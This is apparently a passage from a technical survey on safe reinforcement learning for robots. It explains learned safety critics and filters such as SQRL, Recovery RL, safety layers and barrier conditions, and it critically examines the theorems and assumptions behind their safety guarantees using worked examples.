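Some failures, such as a drink spilling or a pile of blocks toppling, are hard to simulate, and it is hard to define a safety margin directly from the numbers in a camera image. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action. A classifier trained on labelled images provides the safety margin, which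 is negative for failures. The critic then learns from sequences predicted by the world model, using the worst-margin equation. In one experiment the compressed state has 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution on a grid.

The source environment is then itself learned. The agent can fail in it repeatedly without breaking anything, but the world model covers only the kinds of failure that occur in its training data. Someone still has to cause real failures, such as spilled drinks, or find recordings of them.

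*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studies what happens when a world model is trained on images from a moving robot that never show it entering the failure region. The model can then predict a harmless future for an action that ends in failure, and the critic will learn that the action is safe. The paper proposes accounting for the world model's uncertainty both when training the critic and when using it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also addresses wrong predictions, which suggests that the problem was still not considered solved. The critic depends on the learned world model and classifier, so an error in either can mislead it even if its own training worked perfectly.

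## How a learned safety function restrains an agent

A safety critic only produces a score, so a separate rule has to use that score to change what the agent does. Most rules work as safety filters, which check proposed actions at run time and block or change those that score as unsafe. Others use the score to train the task policy.

In this example, a warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf it must not hit. Its only action is a throttle setting a between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full power), and its task policy proposes 0.8. The table gives invented values from two critics, one estimating the probability of a collision and the other the smallest future margin between the robot and the shelf, in metres.

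| Throttle | Failure score | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.1 |

For positive throttle, the failure score is 0.04 + 0.3a. With a safety threshold of 0.10, the proposal is too risky.

### Refusing the action or taking over

SQRL rejects the action and draws another, as it did in the source environment. Among the actions that pass, the agent in the target environment favours those more likely under the task policy, whereas in the source environment it preferred the riskiest. If the samples are 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the robot discards the first two and drives on at 0.1 or 0.

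Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, hand control to a fallback policy instead. They first train the critic and the fallback policy on recorded failures, which they produce on purpose, for example by steering the robot into obstacles. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic scores the action above the threshold, the fallback policy acts instead.
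3. The agent stores the outcome twice, with the proposed action for training the task policy, and with the executed action for training the critic and the fallback policy.
4. The program updates all three.

The fallback policy learns to choose actions with the lowest failure score, so here it brakes fully. This works even if the task policy would never propose a safe action, but it makes the robot stop when a throttle of 0.2 would have been acceptable.

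### The nearest acceptable action

A third rule takes the acceptable action closest to the proposal, here 0.2. Finding it is easy with a single throttle and hard with dozens of motor commands. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid the search by using a simple model. Their "safety layer" predicts a measured quantity c, such as the temperature in a data centre, one time step ahead, and assumes that the action affects it linearly:

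c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

A neural network computes the sensitivity g(s) from the state. If the prediction exceeds a limit C, the layer shifts the action just far enough to meet the limit:

a* = a − λ · g(s), where λ = max{ 0, (g(s) · a + c(s) − C) / (g(s) · g(s)) }

The robot's failure score has the same linear form, with c = 0.04 and g = 0.3. With a limit of 0.10, λ = (0.24 + 0.04 − 0.10) / 0.09 = 2, and the correction lowers the throttle from 0.8 to 0.8 − 2 · 0.3 = 0.2.

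The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, since only one obstacle is the closest. The model also predicts only one step ahead, which they argue is enough for physical systems whose actions have short-term consequences, if the limit leaves some slack for inertia. One step would have been too few for the gas turbine that Hans and colleagues studied.

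A safety critic looks further ahead, but its score is usually not linear in the action, so the filter has to search. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of gradient steps towards the nearest acceptable action, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a second network to do this work in advance. It receives the state and the proposal and outputs a corrected action, a*. Written for the robot's failure score, the training minimizes:

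(a* − a)² + λ · max{ 0, F(s, a*) − 0.10 }

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalizes a score above the threshold. The weight λ has to be large enough to keep the score from exceeding the threshold. At λ = 2, the minimum is at a throttle of 0.5, which still scores 0.19. From λ = 4 upwards, it is at a throttle of 0.2. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, cutting the final weight to a quarter lowered the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%. Dalal and colleagues had tried solving a similar minimization for each action, and found it slow and numerically unstable. Training a network in advance avoids most of that computation at run time. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions, the controller was 18 times slower and no safer.

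### A learned correction without a threshold

ResSafe, a method for humanoid robots, has no threshold at all. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, describe it and adapt it to a robot hand. The task policy stays fixed, and a second policy learns a correction δ, so that the robot executes a + δ. ResSafe rewards this second policy with 1 − λ · ‖δ‖² for every step without a failure. A large correction can make the reward negative, and the policy might then do better by failing early, so the original method adds a large penalty for failure. Chuang and colleagues use a reward that is always positive:

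reward = 1 / (1 + w · ‖δ‖² / n)

Here n is the number of motor commands, and w sets how much a correction reduces the reward. With w = 0.5, lowering the robot's throttle by 0.6 reduces the reward for that step from 1 to 0.85. With a discount factor of 0.99, running for ever without failures or corrections is worth 100, so giving up 0.15 is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a failure by about 0.15 percentage points. Training therefore encourages the policy to adjust many actions that a threshold would let through. But the policy may also correct a dangerous action too little. If it has learned a correction of −0.5, the robot drives on at a throttle of 0.3, with a failure score of 0.13.

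### A penalty in training

The score can also enter the task policy's training objective. Srinivasan and colleagues do this in the target environment, in addition to filtering, by adding the term:

ν · (threshold − F(s, a))

The multiplier ν sets how heavily risk is penalized. At ν = 2, the throttle of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.36, so it stays preferable to 0.2 only if it earns at least 0.36 more reward. Training raises ν while the average score is above the threshold and lowers it while the average is below. A cruder version subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each actual failure, so the agent must fail repeatedly before the penalty has an effect.

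A penalty changes the actions the policy proposes later but doesn't block the one it proposes now. Without a filter, the robot drives on at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues also object that a single policy must then pursue two aims that may conflict. A small penalty weight permits failures, a large one makes the agent too cautious, and adjusting the weight automatically can make training unstable. This objection applies mainly to penalties used alone. In SQRL, the filter still checks every action, and the penalty encourages the policy to propose actions that will pass.

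### When no action passes

If every sampled action scores above the threshold, SQRL's agent takes the one with the lowest score. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that such actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode. The rule works poorly when the task policy proposes only similar actions. If the samples are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the warehouse robot drives at 0.6, which scores 0.22, although braking, which was not sampled, would score 0.01.

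Recovery RL's fallback policy does not depend on the task policy's samples, but the agent executes the fallback action without checking its score. In most of their tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the fallback policy was already in control when a failure occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the fallback policy could not prevent the failure. They suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor.

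In an unviable state, where failure is certain whatever the agent does, the meaning of the lowest score depends on the critic. If the critic gives the exact probability of failure without a discount, every action scores 1 and the scores give no guidance. With a discount, the action that delays failure longest scores lowest. With a worst-margin critic, the action that leads to the mildest failure scores lowest, and severity is usually what matters in such a state.

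Zhang and colleagues use a critic of this last kind. When no action passes, their penalty applies to every action, and a large λ pushes the correction towards the least predicted harm. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stay out of areas that represented people, and did not count a fall as a failure. When pushed too hard to stay upright, the robot fell away from the protected area. The same policies did this in demonstrations on a physical robot.

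### Hard switches and smooth corrections

Suppose the warehouse robot uses the worst-margin critic with a threshold of zero. A hard switch allows the proposed throttle of 0.8 because its margin of 0.1 m is positive. The robot keeps accelerating until a proposal's margin turns negative, then brakes fully. Braking restores some margin, so the task policy regains control and proposes 0.8 again. The robot may alternate rapidly between the two policies, which engineers call chattering.

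A barrier condition avoids this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. In the version that Chuang and colleagues tested, the filter takes the action closest to the proposal that satisfies:

Q(s, a) ≥ β · Q(s, a_safe)

Q is the worst margin, a_safe is the fallback policy's action, and β is at least 0 and less than 1. Full braking has a margin of 1.0 m, so β = 0.4 requires a margin of at least 0.4 m and lowers the throttle to 0.2. If the critic is exact, the largest margin the robot can still secure after each step is at least β times what it was before. With β = 0.8 and a starting margin of 1 m, at least about 0.11 m remains after ten steps, so the robot slows down gradually.

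The smooth filter also changes actions that were still safe, such as the throttle of 0.8 here. Neither filter corrects a biased critic. If the critic overestimates every margin by 0.1 m, either filter can let the robot go 0.1 m too far, unless its designers set the threshold above zero. In Chuang and colleagues' simulations of a robot hand, the smooth filter dropped fewer objects than the hard switch, and ResSafe's correction balanced safety and success better than either.

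### Which action gets the credit

A filter can prevent the task policy from learning the consequences of its own proposals. Suppose the policy proposes 0.8, the fallback policy brakes, and the robot stops without earning a reward. If the agent stores this outcome under the executed action, −1, the task policy learns that braking earns no reward but learns nothing about 0.8, so it may propose 0.8 again.

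Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the actions in the training data. For the task policy, they store the outcome with the proposed action, so the policy learns that proposing 0.8 near the shelf brings the robot to a halt. The critic and the fallback policy learn from the action the robot took, because they have to predict its physical effects. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the test task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling any.

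Relabelling treats the filter as part of the environment, so the task policy learns consequences of its actions that hold only while the filter is on. With the filter off, a throttle of 0.8 no longer leads to a harmless stop. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters actions with a barrier condition during training so that the policy can later run without the filter. Its trained humanoid robot avoids obstacles and climbs stairs with no run-time filter.

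Filters that choose the nearest acceptable action cause another problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. When the filter turns proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 all into 0.2, they earn the same reward, so the policy gets no signal to move from 0.8 towards 0.3. Some algorithms include the filter in the policy and compute gradients through it, so the gradient in this direction is exactly zero. Others treat the filter as part of the environment and rely on a learned estimate of the reward to capture its effect. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did less harm in the second design, although with suitable remedies the first could match or beat it.

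A common remedy is to penalise the policy for the size of the correction. A throttle of 0.8 then receives a larger penalty than 0.3, which restores the incentive to move towards safety. In principle, the penalty need not change which behaviour is best, because proposing 0.2 directly has the same effect as proposing 0.8 and incurs no penalty.

### Whether filtering costs performance

Many researchers expect a filter to lower the reward an agent can reach, because it blocks some exploration and because a task policy that does not account for the filter may keep triggering it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that, with policies that imitate demonstrations, a barrier filter often pushed the robot into unfamiliar states from which the policy had trouble recovering. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a 51% higher task success rate in simulation.

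Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this loss is avoidable if the policy trains with the filter on and the filter is perfect. Their definition starts from the largest invariant safe set, in which the agent can avoid failure with certainty. In each of these states, a perfect filter meets two conditions:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps it in the set.
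- If the proposal would already keep it there, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also requires that the set is not empty, every training episode starts inside it, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter stay the same over time. Under these conditions, three results hold. First, the agent never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. Second, an algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter on, provided its usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible with the filter on, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

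The proof of the third claim compares two Bellman equations. With φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes, their right-hand sides are equal:

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] } = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

On the left side, the agent may propose any action, but the filter executes only safe ones, and the next state s′ follows from the executed action. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can still take any of them. The same actions are therefore available on both sides, and because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution.

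The theorem holds even if the filter substitutes full braking rather than the nearest safe action, because the policy can learn to propose the better safe action itself. It does not cover a barrier filter with β above 0, because that filter changes safe proposals. It also does not cover Recovery RL's filter as it normally runs, because the critic and fallback policy keep changing during training. Nor does it apply to environments where every state carries some risk, because the invariant safe set is then empty.

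The comparison is with the best safe policy, whose reward may be much lower than an unsafe policy's. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the reward rises as a moving mass approaches positions outside its permitted range. A controller that broke the limit in every episode scored −187, the best safe controller −219, and FAITH −221, so the limit itself accounted for nearly all of the gap between FAITH and the unsafe controller.

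Learned filters make two kinds of error. If a filter rejects harmless actions, training can at best produce the best policy that the filter permits. A filter may also accept actions that make failure unavoidable, in which case the safety guarantee no longer holds and the policy may learn to take those actions to gain reward.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. With the first, which relied on a learned critic, the car still failed, but less often than with two methods that had no filter. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came almost to a stop without failing. With this filter, the car had no failures in five training runs on each of two tasks. With both filters, the car earned at least as much reward as with the other methods. The second filter depends on an accurate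 simulation, which a robot in a new environment may not have. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to FAITH, but state that it doesn't guarantee that their trained controller is safe, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

Their experiments support training the policy with the filter on. On a driving task, the average return was 19.2 when the policy learned from the filtered outcomes and 9.0 when it did not. A new policy trained with the finished filter reached 18.5 without a failure, so the filter also worked with a policy it was not trained alongside, though the task and dynamics were the same. Oh and colleagues say that one filter can serve any number of task policies only while the dynamics and the failure states stay the same.

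### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold makes the agent more cautious. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.04 bars the warehouse robot from using any positive throttle, and raising it to 0.19 allows throttle up to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, an agent in SQRL's simulations took a long detour around two lava pits, and with 0.2 it went straight between them. Other filters have similar settings, such as β in the barrier condition and w in Chuang and colleagues' version of ResSafe. Chuang and colleagues train one network for the whole range of w from 0 to 2, so an operator can change the robot's caution without retraining the network.

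The threshold is not the share of episodes in which the agent may fail. Suppose every step carries the same probability p of a failure at the next step. SQRL's critic, with discount γ, then gives the score:

F = γ · p / (1 − γ · (1 − p))

With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, a score at the default threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a 4.8% chance of failure per step. An agent that takes this risk at every step has a 91% chance of failing within 50 steps, even though each action passes the filter. A discount closer to 1 brings the score closer to the agent's overall chance of failing.

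Designers therefore usually find the threshold by trial and error. Oh and colleagues tried a range of values for their critic-based filter and kept those with the highest return and the fewest failures, which were 0.4 on one task and 0.1 on the other. A threshold of 0 would have been enough with an exact worst-margin critic. Both values were chosen in a simulator, and they may not suit a real machine if the critic makes different errors there.

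## Theorems about learned safety functions and what they assume

Oh and colleagues proved what a perfect filter can achieve, but a learned filter makes mistakes. Other theorems cover learned safety functions, and most of them guarantee a low probability of failure. Their value depends on whether a real machine can meet their assumptions.

### SQRL's guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a lemma and a theorem about SQRL's restricted policy, which takes only actions that the critic scores below the threshold ε. The lemma puts the discounted probability that such a policy fails at no more than ε. The theorem adds that every policy that arises during training in the target environment obeys the restriction, so the bound holds throughout training. They make four assumptions for this analysis, and state that they do not make them in their experiments:

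1. **Exact critic.** For every state and action the agent experiences, the critic gives the true discounted probability of failure.
2. **No small risks.** An action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability above ε.
3. **Full coverage.** The source data include every state and action that the agent meets in the target environment.
4. **A way out.** In every state that is not a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another state that is not a failure.

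The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the restricted policy failed with a discounted probability of ε or more. It would at some point have to take an action that can lead directly to a failure state. Because the theorem assumes that small risks do not exist, this action fails with a probability above ε, so an exact critic would score it above ε and the agent would have rejected it. The way out ensures that the agent has another action to take.

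A shorter argument gives the same bound if the critic is exact for the restricted policy itself. The policy's failure probability in a state is then the average score of the actions it takes there, and an average of numbers below ε is also below ε. This version doesn't need the assumption about small risks. It also covers imperfect critics, since the failure probability stays below ε + e if the critic never underestimates a risk by more than e. But nobody knows e for a trained network, and establishing it for a particular network is a problem for formal verification.

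### An exact critic for a changing policy

Each policy update in the target environment can make the critic's scores outdated. A corollary by Srinivasan and colleagues assumes a freshly evaluated critic for every new policy, but their published procedure does not update the critic in the target environment. The proof of the theorem uses the critic from the source environment and relies on the claim that any policy this critic restricts will be at least as safe as the policy it was trained with.

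This claim can be false. Suppose an agent can always choose between a careful action, which never fails, and a hasty one, which fails at the next step with probability 0.14. That probability is above SQRL's default threshold of 0.1, so the environment has no small risks in the theorem's sense. If the source policy is nearly always careful, the hasty action scores about 0.7 · 0.14 = 0.098, and the filter accepts it. Suppose a new task then rewards speed, and the agent learns to take the hasty action every time. Its discounted failure probability is 0.098 / (1 − 0.7 · 0.86) = 0.25, two and a half times the threshold, and its chance of failing within 50 steps is over 99.9%.

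The proof wrongly treats a probability above ε as a discounted score above ε. Assuming that every direct risk of failure exceeds ε/γ, here 0.143, would fix it. The filter would then refuse every action that could lead directly to a failure, and the agent would never fail. But this assumption excludes the small risks that a threshold is supposed to limit, such as a walking robot's 1% chance of stumbling at each step.

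### The remaining assumptions

In a system without randomness, it is a very strong assumption that every non-failure state has a successor that is also not a failure. That successor must then have a non-failure successor of its own, and so on forever, so unviable states cannot exist. The gas turbine violates this assumption, and so does the cart on the slope, where both actions in state D lead over the cliff. In a system that satisfies the assumption, an agent could stay safe by looking one step ahead, so it would hardly need a safety critic.

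In a random environment, the assumption is instead too weak. An action that fails 99 times out of 100 satisfies it, even though the filter will reject that action. If the filter rejects every action, SQRL takes the one with the lowest score, and the bound no longer holds.

A robot whose joint angles vary continuously cannot achieve full coverage, because it practically never returns to exactly the same state. The network has to fill the gaps between recorded states, and the theorem does not limit its errors there. A new task widens the gaps, since a robot that has to run faster reaches joint speeds missing from its old data. Srinivasan and colleagues identify handling such unfamiliar inputs as future work.

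A more basic problem is that the critic's exact value is the failure probability under the source dynamics, and the proof never connects these to the target environment's dynamics. Suppose the slope ices over, so that the cart's brakes no longer hold in B. The critic still scores braking there at 0, which is correct for the dry slope, but the cart goes over the cliff. The theorem applies only if the dynamics stay the same, so it doesn't cover one of the paper's own tests, which raises the friction under a walking robot's feet by 25%.

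Even if all four assumptions hold, the bound applies to the discounted probability of failure, which gives little weight to distant failures. The walking robot's episodes last 500 steps, so keeping the discounted probability to at most 0.1 does not by itself usefully limit the chance of a fall during an episode.

### A bound for a critic that overestimates risk

Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't assume an exact critic. The critic in their method, CSC, overestimates risk on average, and they use this to bound the failure probability after each policy update. Their theorem concerns learning in a single environment, so it doesn't address transfer either. Each update may change the policy only slightly. The researchers measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and keep its average at or below a step limit δ.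 With probability at least 1 − ω, the new policy then satisfies:

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

- χ is the failure probability per episode that the designer allows.
- ζ is the error in the measured failure rate of the old policy. It shrinks as the agent collects more data and grows if the designer wants more certainty, meaning a smaller ω.
- Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the safety advantage. An action's safety advantage is its failure score minus the average score of the old policy's actions in the same state, so a positive value means that the action is more dangerous than usual.
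- ε_C is the largest expected safety advantage, positive or negative. It measures how much the new policy's actions differ in danger from the old policy's in the state where they differ most.
- γ is the discount factor.

The last term accounts for the change in policy, because the data come from states that the old policy visits and the new policy may visit others. The square in the denominator makes this term very large for an agent with a long horizon.

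Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 and a step limit of 0.01 in their experiments. With these values, the bound multiplies ε_C by √0.02 · 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1, so unless the overestimate lowers the bound, ε_C would have to be below 0.0007.

The overestimate helps, because dividing by 1 − γ multiplies it by 100. It cancels the last term if Δ is at least 14 times ε_C. But ε_C depends on the new policy, so nobody can calculate it before the update. The paper instead uses an upper bound of 2 for ε_C, because the program caps the critic's scores at 1. Guaranteeing a failure probability below χ then requires Δ to exceed 28, which is impossible for a critic with scores between 0 and 1.

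ε_C may be much smaller. If it were 0.01, an overestimate of 0.14 would be enough, but a critic that adds 0.14 to the average action's score would make CSC's filter reject almost every action. The filter accepts an action only if its score is at most (1 − γ) times the difference between χ and the latest measured failure rate. With χ at 0.03, as in the main experiments, this threshold never exceeds 0.0003.

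Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognise this conflict and note that with a strongly overestimating critic, the agent would never find an acceptable action. Their program therefore stops after 100 attempts and takes the action with the lowest score, which they concede breaks the guarantee early in training. The derivation also uses an inequality for discounted returns, so strictly speaking the bound applies to the discounted failure probability. With a discount of 0.99, a failure at the end of a 500-step episode has a weight of less than 0.01.

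Another theorem in the paper limits the total number of failures. If χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t during training, the total grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so taking four times as many samples at most doubles the limit. The proof drops the last two terms of the bound above, which is valid only under the same condition, that the overestimate cancels the effect of the policy change.

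### CSC in simulation

The experiments are better evidence for CSC than the bound is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used five simulated environments. In two of them, a point and a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In another two, a robot arm had to push a block, once without toppling it and once without pushing it out of a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already keep it standing. CSC reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned similar or higher reward. Two of the other methods, one of which used an ensemble of 20 critics, also came close to zero failures but took longer. Each result comes from four training runs.

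Failures still occurred when the researchers set the allowed failure rate to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory cannot account for precisely. The failure rate fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. A robot trained in the real world would have suffered the failures before that point.

The paper also reports nearly the same performance with α, the weight that makes the critic pessimistic, set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The theorem requires α to be large enough for the overestimate to cancel the last term. Since performance barely changed across this hundredfold range, the improvement may come more from having a critic and a filter at all than from the mechanism in the proof.

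### How small differences in dynamics add up

A short calculation shows how much a change in dynamics can matter for a fixed policy. Suppose that, in every state, the source and target environments assign the same probabilities to the next state except for a share of at most η. One can then imagine running them side by side from the same starting state, so that at each step they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. The two runs are identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − η)^T, and in that case either both fail or neither does. So the failure probabilities over T steps differ by at most:

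1 − (1 − η)^T

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the inequality behind this, which is that the two state distributions after t steps overlap by at least (1 − η)^t. The table shows the largest possible difference in failure probability.

| Mismatch per step, η | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
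| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

A robot that chooses 50 actions per second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. A simulator that predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time could therefore be badly wrong about whether the robot will still be standing at the end.

No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. If a simulated robot stands still forever and the real one topples with probability η at each step, the simulated robot never fails, but the real one fails within T steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − η)^T. Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of two-state environments to show that their bound on errors in predicted return cannot be tightened either. The 2002 simulation lemma, which they improve on, lets the accumulated mismatch in probability exceed 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and η = 0.02, the lemma allows an error of 198 in a return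 that cannot exceed 100, while their bound allows an error of 66.

A discounted critic would assign this risk a value close to zero, even if it were retrained perfectly on the real robot. With η = 0.001 and SQRL's default discount, the value for standing still is only 0.0023.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every difference as potentially fatal. If a real robot's leg is 1% heavier than the simulated one and both systems are deterministic, every next state differs slightly from the prediction. The mismatch η is then 1 and the bound is useless, even if the robot walks well. A more informative theorem has to use the fact that small deviations often stay small.

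### A controller that corrects deviations

In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) prove such a theorem for cascade systems, in which an inner part influences an outer part but not the other way round. For example, a quadrotor's tilt determines how its position changes, but its position has no effect on its tilt. The researchers train the policy in a simplified model where the quadrotor takes on any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a conventional controller makes the actual tilt follow the command, with some delay.

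Suppose the policy's expected number of unsafe steps per episode in the simplified model is at most δ. Its failure probability there is then also at most δ. On the full system, the probability of staying safe for the whole episode is at least:

1 − δ − L · (e₀ + β · D) / (1 − α)

Here the tracking error is the gap between the commanded and actual inner state, and e₀ is its initial value. At each step, the controller leaves at most a fraction α of the error, and a change in the command adds at most β times the size of that change. D is the total expected change in commands over the episode. L bounds how much the probabilities of the next outer state can change per unit of tracking error.

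The proof adds up the mismatch at each step, much as in the calculation above, but here each step's mismatch is at most L times the current tracking error. The controller keeps shrinking this error, so the effects of any one command change add up to a finite total, which gives the factor 1/(1 − α). The bound has no separate term for episode length, but it can still get worse over time because D keeps growing if the policy keeps changing its commands.

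An engineer could measure most of these quantities on a real controller, which is a clear advantage over assuming an exact critic, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Suppose gusts change the quadrotor's horizontal speed randomly by about 0.1 m/s (one standard deviation) per step of 0.05 seconds. Near hover, L is then about 2 per radian of tilt. With no initial error, α = 0.5, β = 1 and δ = 0.025, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.975 − 4D. It drops to zero once the commands change by a total of 0.24 radians, or 14 degrees. To guarantee 90%, the total must stay at about 1 degree, but a quadrotor has to tilt further than that to speed up and again to slow down. Weaker gusts make L larger and the bound worse, because the outcomes of slightly different tilts then overlap less.

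Rabiei and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to a goal without crossing a vertical line. They varied the tilt controller's speed and damping, and ran each setting from 100 starting positions and speeds. The quadrotor crossed the line only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors. This agrees with the direction of the theorem but doesn't test the size of its bound, because the paper gives no numerical value for it.

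The test also differs from the theorem in two ways. First, the quadrotor's equations contain no randomness, so even a tiny tracking error leads to a different next state and no finite L exists. Second, training limited the average fraction of unsafe steps to 0.025, while the theorem limits the total number per episode. In a 200-step episode, this average would permit five unsafe steps.

Other transfer theorems make different assumptions about the gap. *SPiDR* (2025) penalises the agent during training for entering states where several versions of a simulator disagree. Under its theorem, a policy that meets the cost limit with this penalty also meets it in the real environment. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that this guarantee depends on the assumed range of dynamics. They propose a statistical test whose safety guarantee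 holds however poor the simulator is, but the test needs real data from a policy that is already safe. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) has the agent identify the real dynamics from data, and proves that the real cost exceeds the training limit by at most a constant times the identification error.

### How many failures learning takes

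An agent that learns only from a failure indicator cannot avoid failing. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, prove that it needn't go on failing for ever. They call an action unsafe if it carries any chance of eventual failure, however the agent behaves afterwards. Their procedure assumes at first that every action in every state is safe. It then repeatedly does the following:

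1. Pick at random a state and an action not yet labelled unsafe.
2. Try the action once.
3. Label it unsafe if damage occurs, or if it leads to a state where every action already has that label.

The procedure never labels a safe action unsafe, and it never repeats an action that has caused damage, so the number of failures can't exceed the number of state-action pairs that can lead directly to a failure. On the cart's slope there are two such pairs, braking in D and rolling in D. After one fall from each, the procedure labels both actions in C unsafe, and then rolling in B, without any further falls.

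With n state-action pairs, the expected number of trials until the procedure has found every unsafe pair is at most:

(k + 1) · (n/ρ) · ln(n + 1)

The lag k is the largest number of steps that can pass before an unsafe action's damage appears, and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. In a simulated navigation test, Castellano and colleagues divided the robot's positions, headings and commands into 28,224 state-action pairs. If the transitions were deterministic and the lag were four steps, the bound would be about 1.4 million trials.

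Learning the best policy can take far more than that. The standard limit cited for that problem contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which equals one million when the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent needs accurate averages to rank actions, but it can rule one out after a single accident. In the navigation test, after 20,000 episodes of learning the task, an agent with the finished safety labels reached its goal in all 100 trial runs, while an ordinary agent reached it in 49. But learning the labels had already taken two million episodes.

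The theorem's assumptions fit a simulator better than a robot. It assumes that the procedure can place the agent in any state and that there are finitely many states and actions. Dividing each of 20 joint measurements into ten intervals already gives 10²⁰ states, and the procedure learns nothing about one state from its neighbours. A neural network does generalise across neighbouring states, but this can lead it to label a safe action unsafe or the reverse, and the proof no longer applies.

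On the other hand, the labels could transfer better than a failure probability because they depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If every transition possible in the target environment is also possible in the simulator, every action labelled safe remains safe, however much the probabilities differ. This favours simulators that include a wide range of disturbances.

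The drawback is that an action with a one-in-a-million chance of failure counts as unsafe, so if every action carries some such risk, the procedure forbids everything. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) relaxes the requirement by giving the agent a budget of damage that it may never exceed. Castellano and colleagues also consider a limit on the probability of damage, for the simple case of choosing among machines that each fail at a fixed rate. One accident then doesn't show that a machine is over the limit, so the agent has to try each machine many times. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a machine that fails at most 5% of the time should have no more than a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected. The bound then allows an average of 146 trials for each unsafe machine, and a machine that fails just over 10% of the time would cause damage in about 15 of them.

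## Simulation experiments: safety learned in one environment and used in another

None of these theorems covers a neural network that learns about safety in one environment and is then used in another with a new task and new dynamics. Researchers have tested this case in experiments, mostly with a second simulator as the target environment. They count each failure there as if it had happened on a real machine, although nothing actually breaks.

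### Faster walking and larger turns

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three kinds of simulated task. In the navigation task, an agent has to get past two lava pits, either by crossing the narrow bridge between them or by taking a detour, while random noise disturbs its steps. In the walking task, a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learns to walk at 0.3 m/s in the source environment. In the target environment, it has to reach 0.4 m/s or keep its old speed with 25% more friction. In the third task, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a cube without dropping it, by a quarter turn in the source environment and 1.5 times as far in the target environment.

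The most informative baseline is soft actor-critic without a safety critic. It went through the same two phases as SQRL, so the comparison isolates what the critic and its filter contribute. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested four earlier methods, which handle risk by optimizing performance when outcomes are bad, by taking cautious reward estimates from an ensemble, or by penalizing risk in the training objective.

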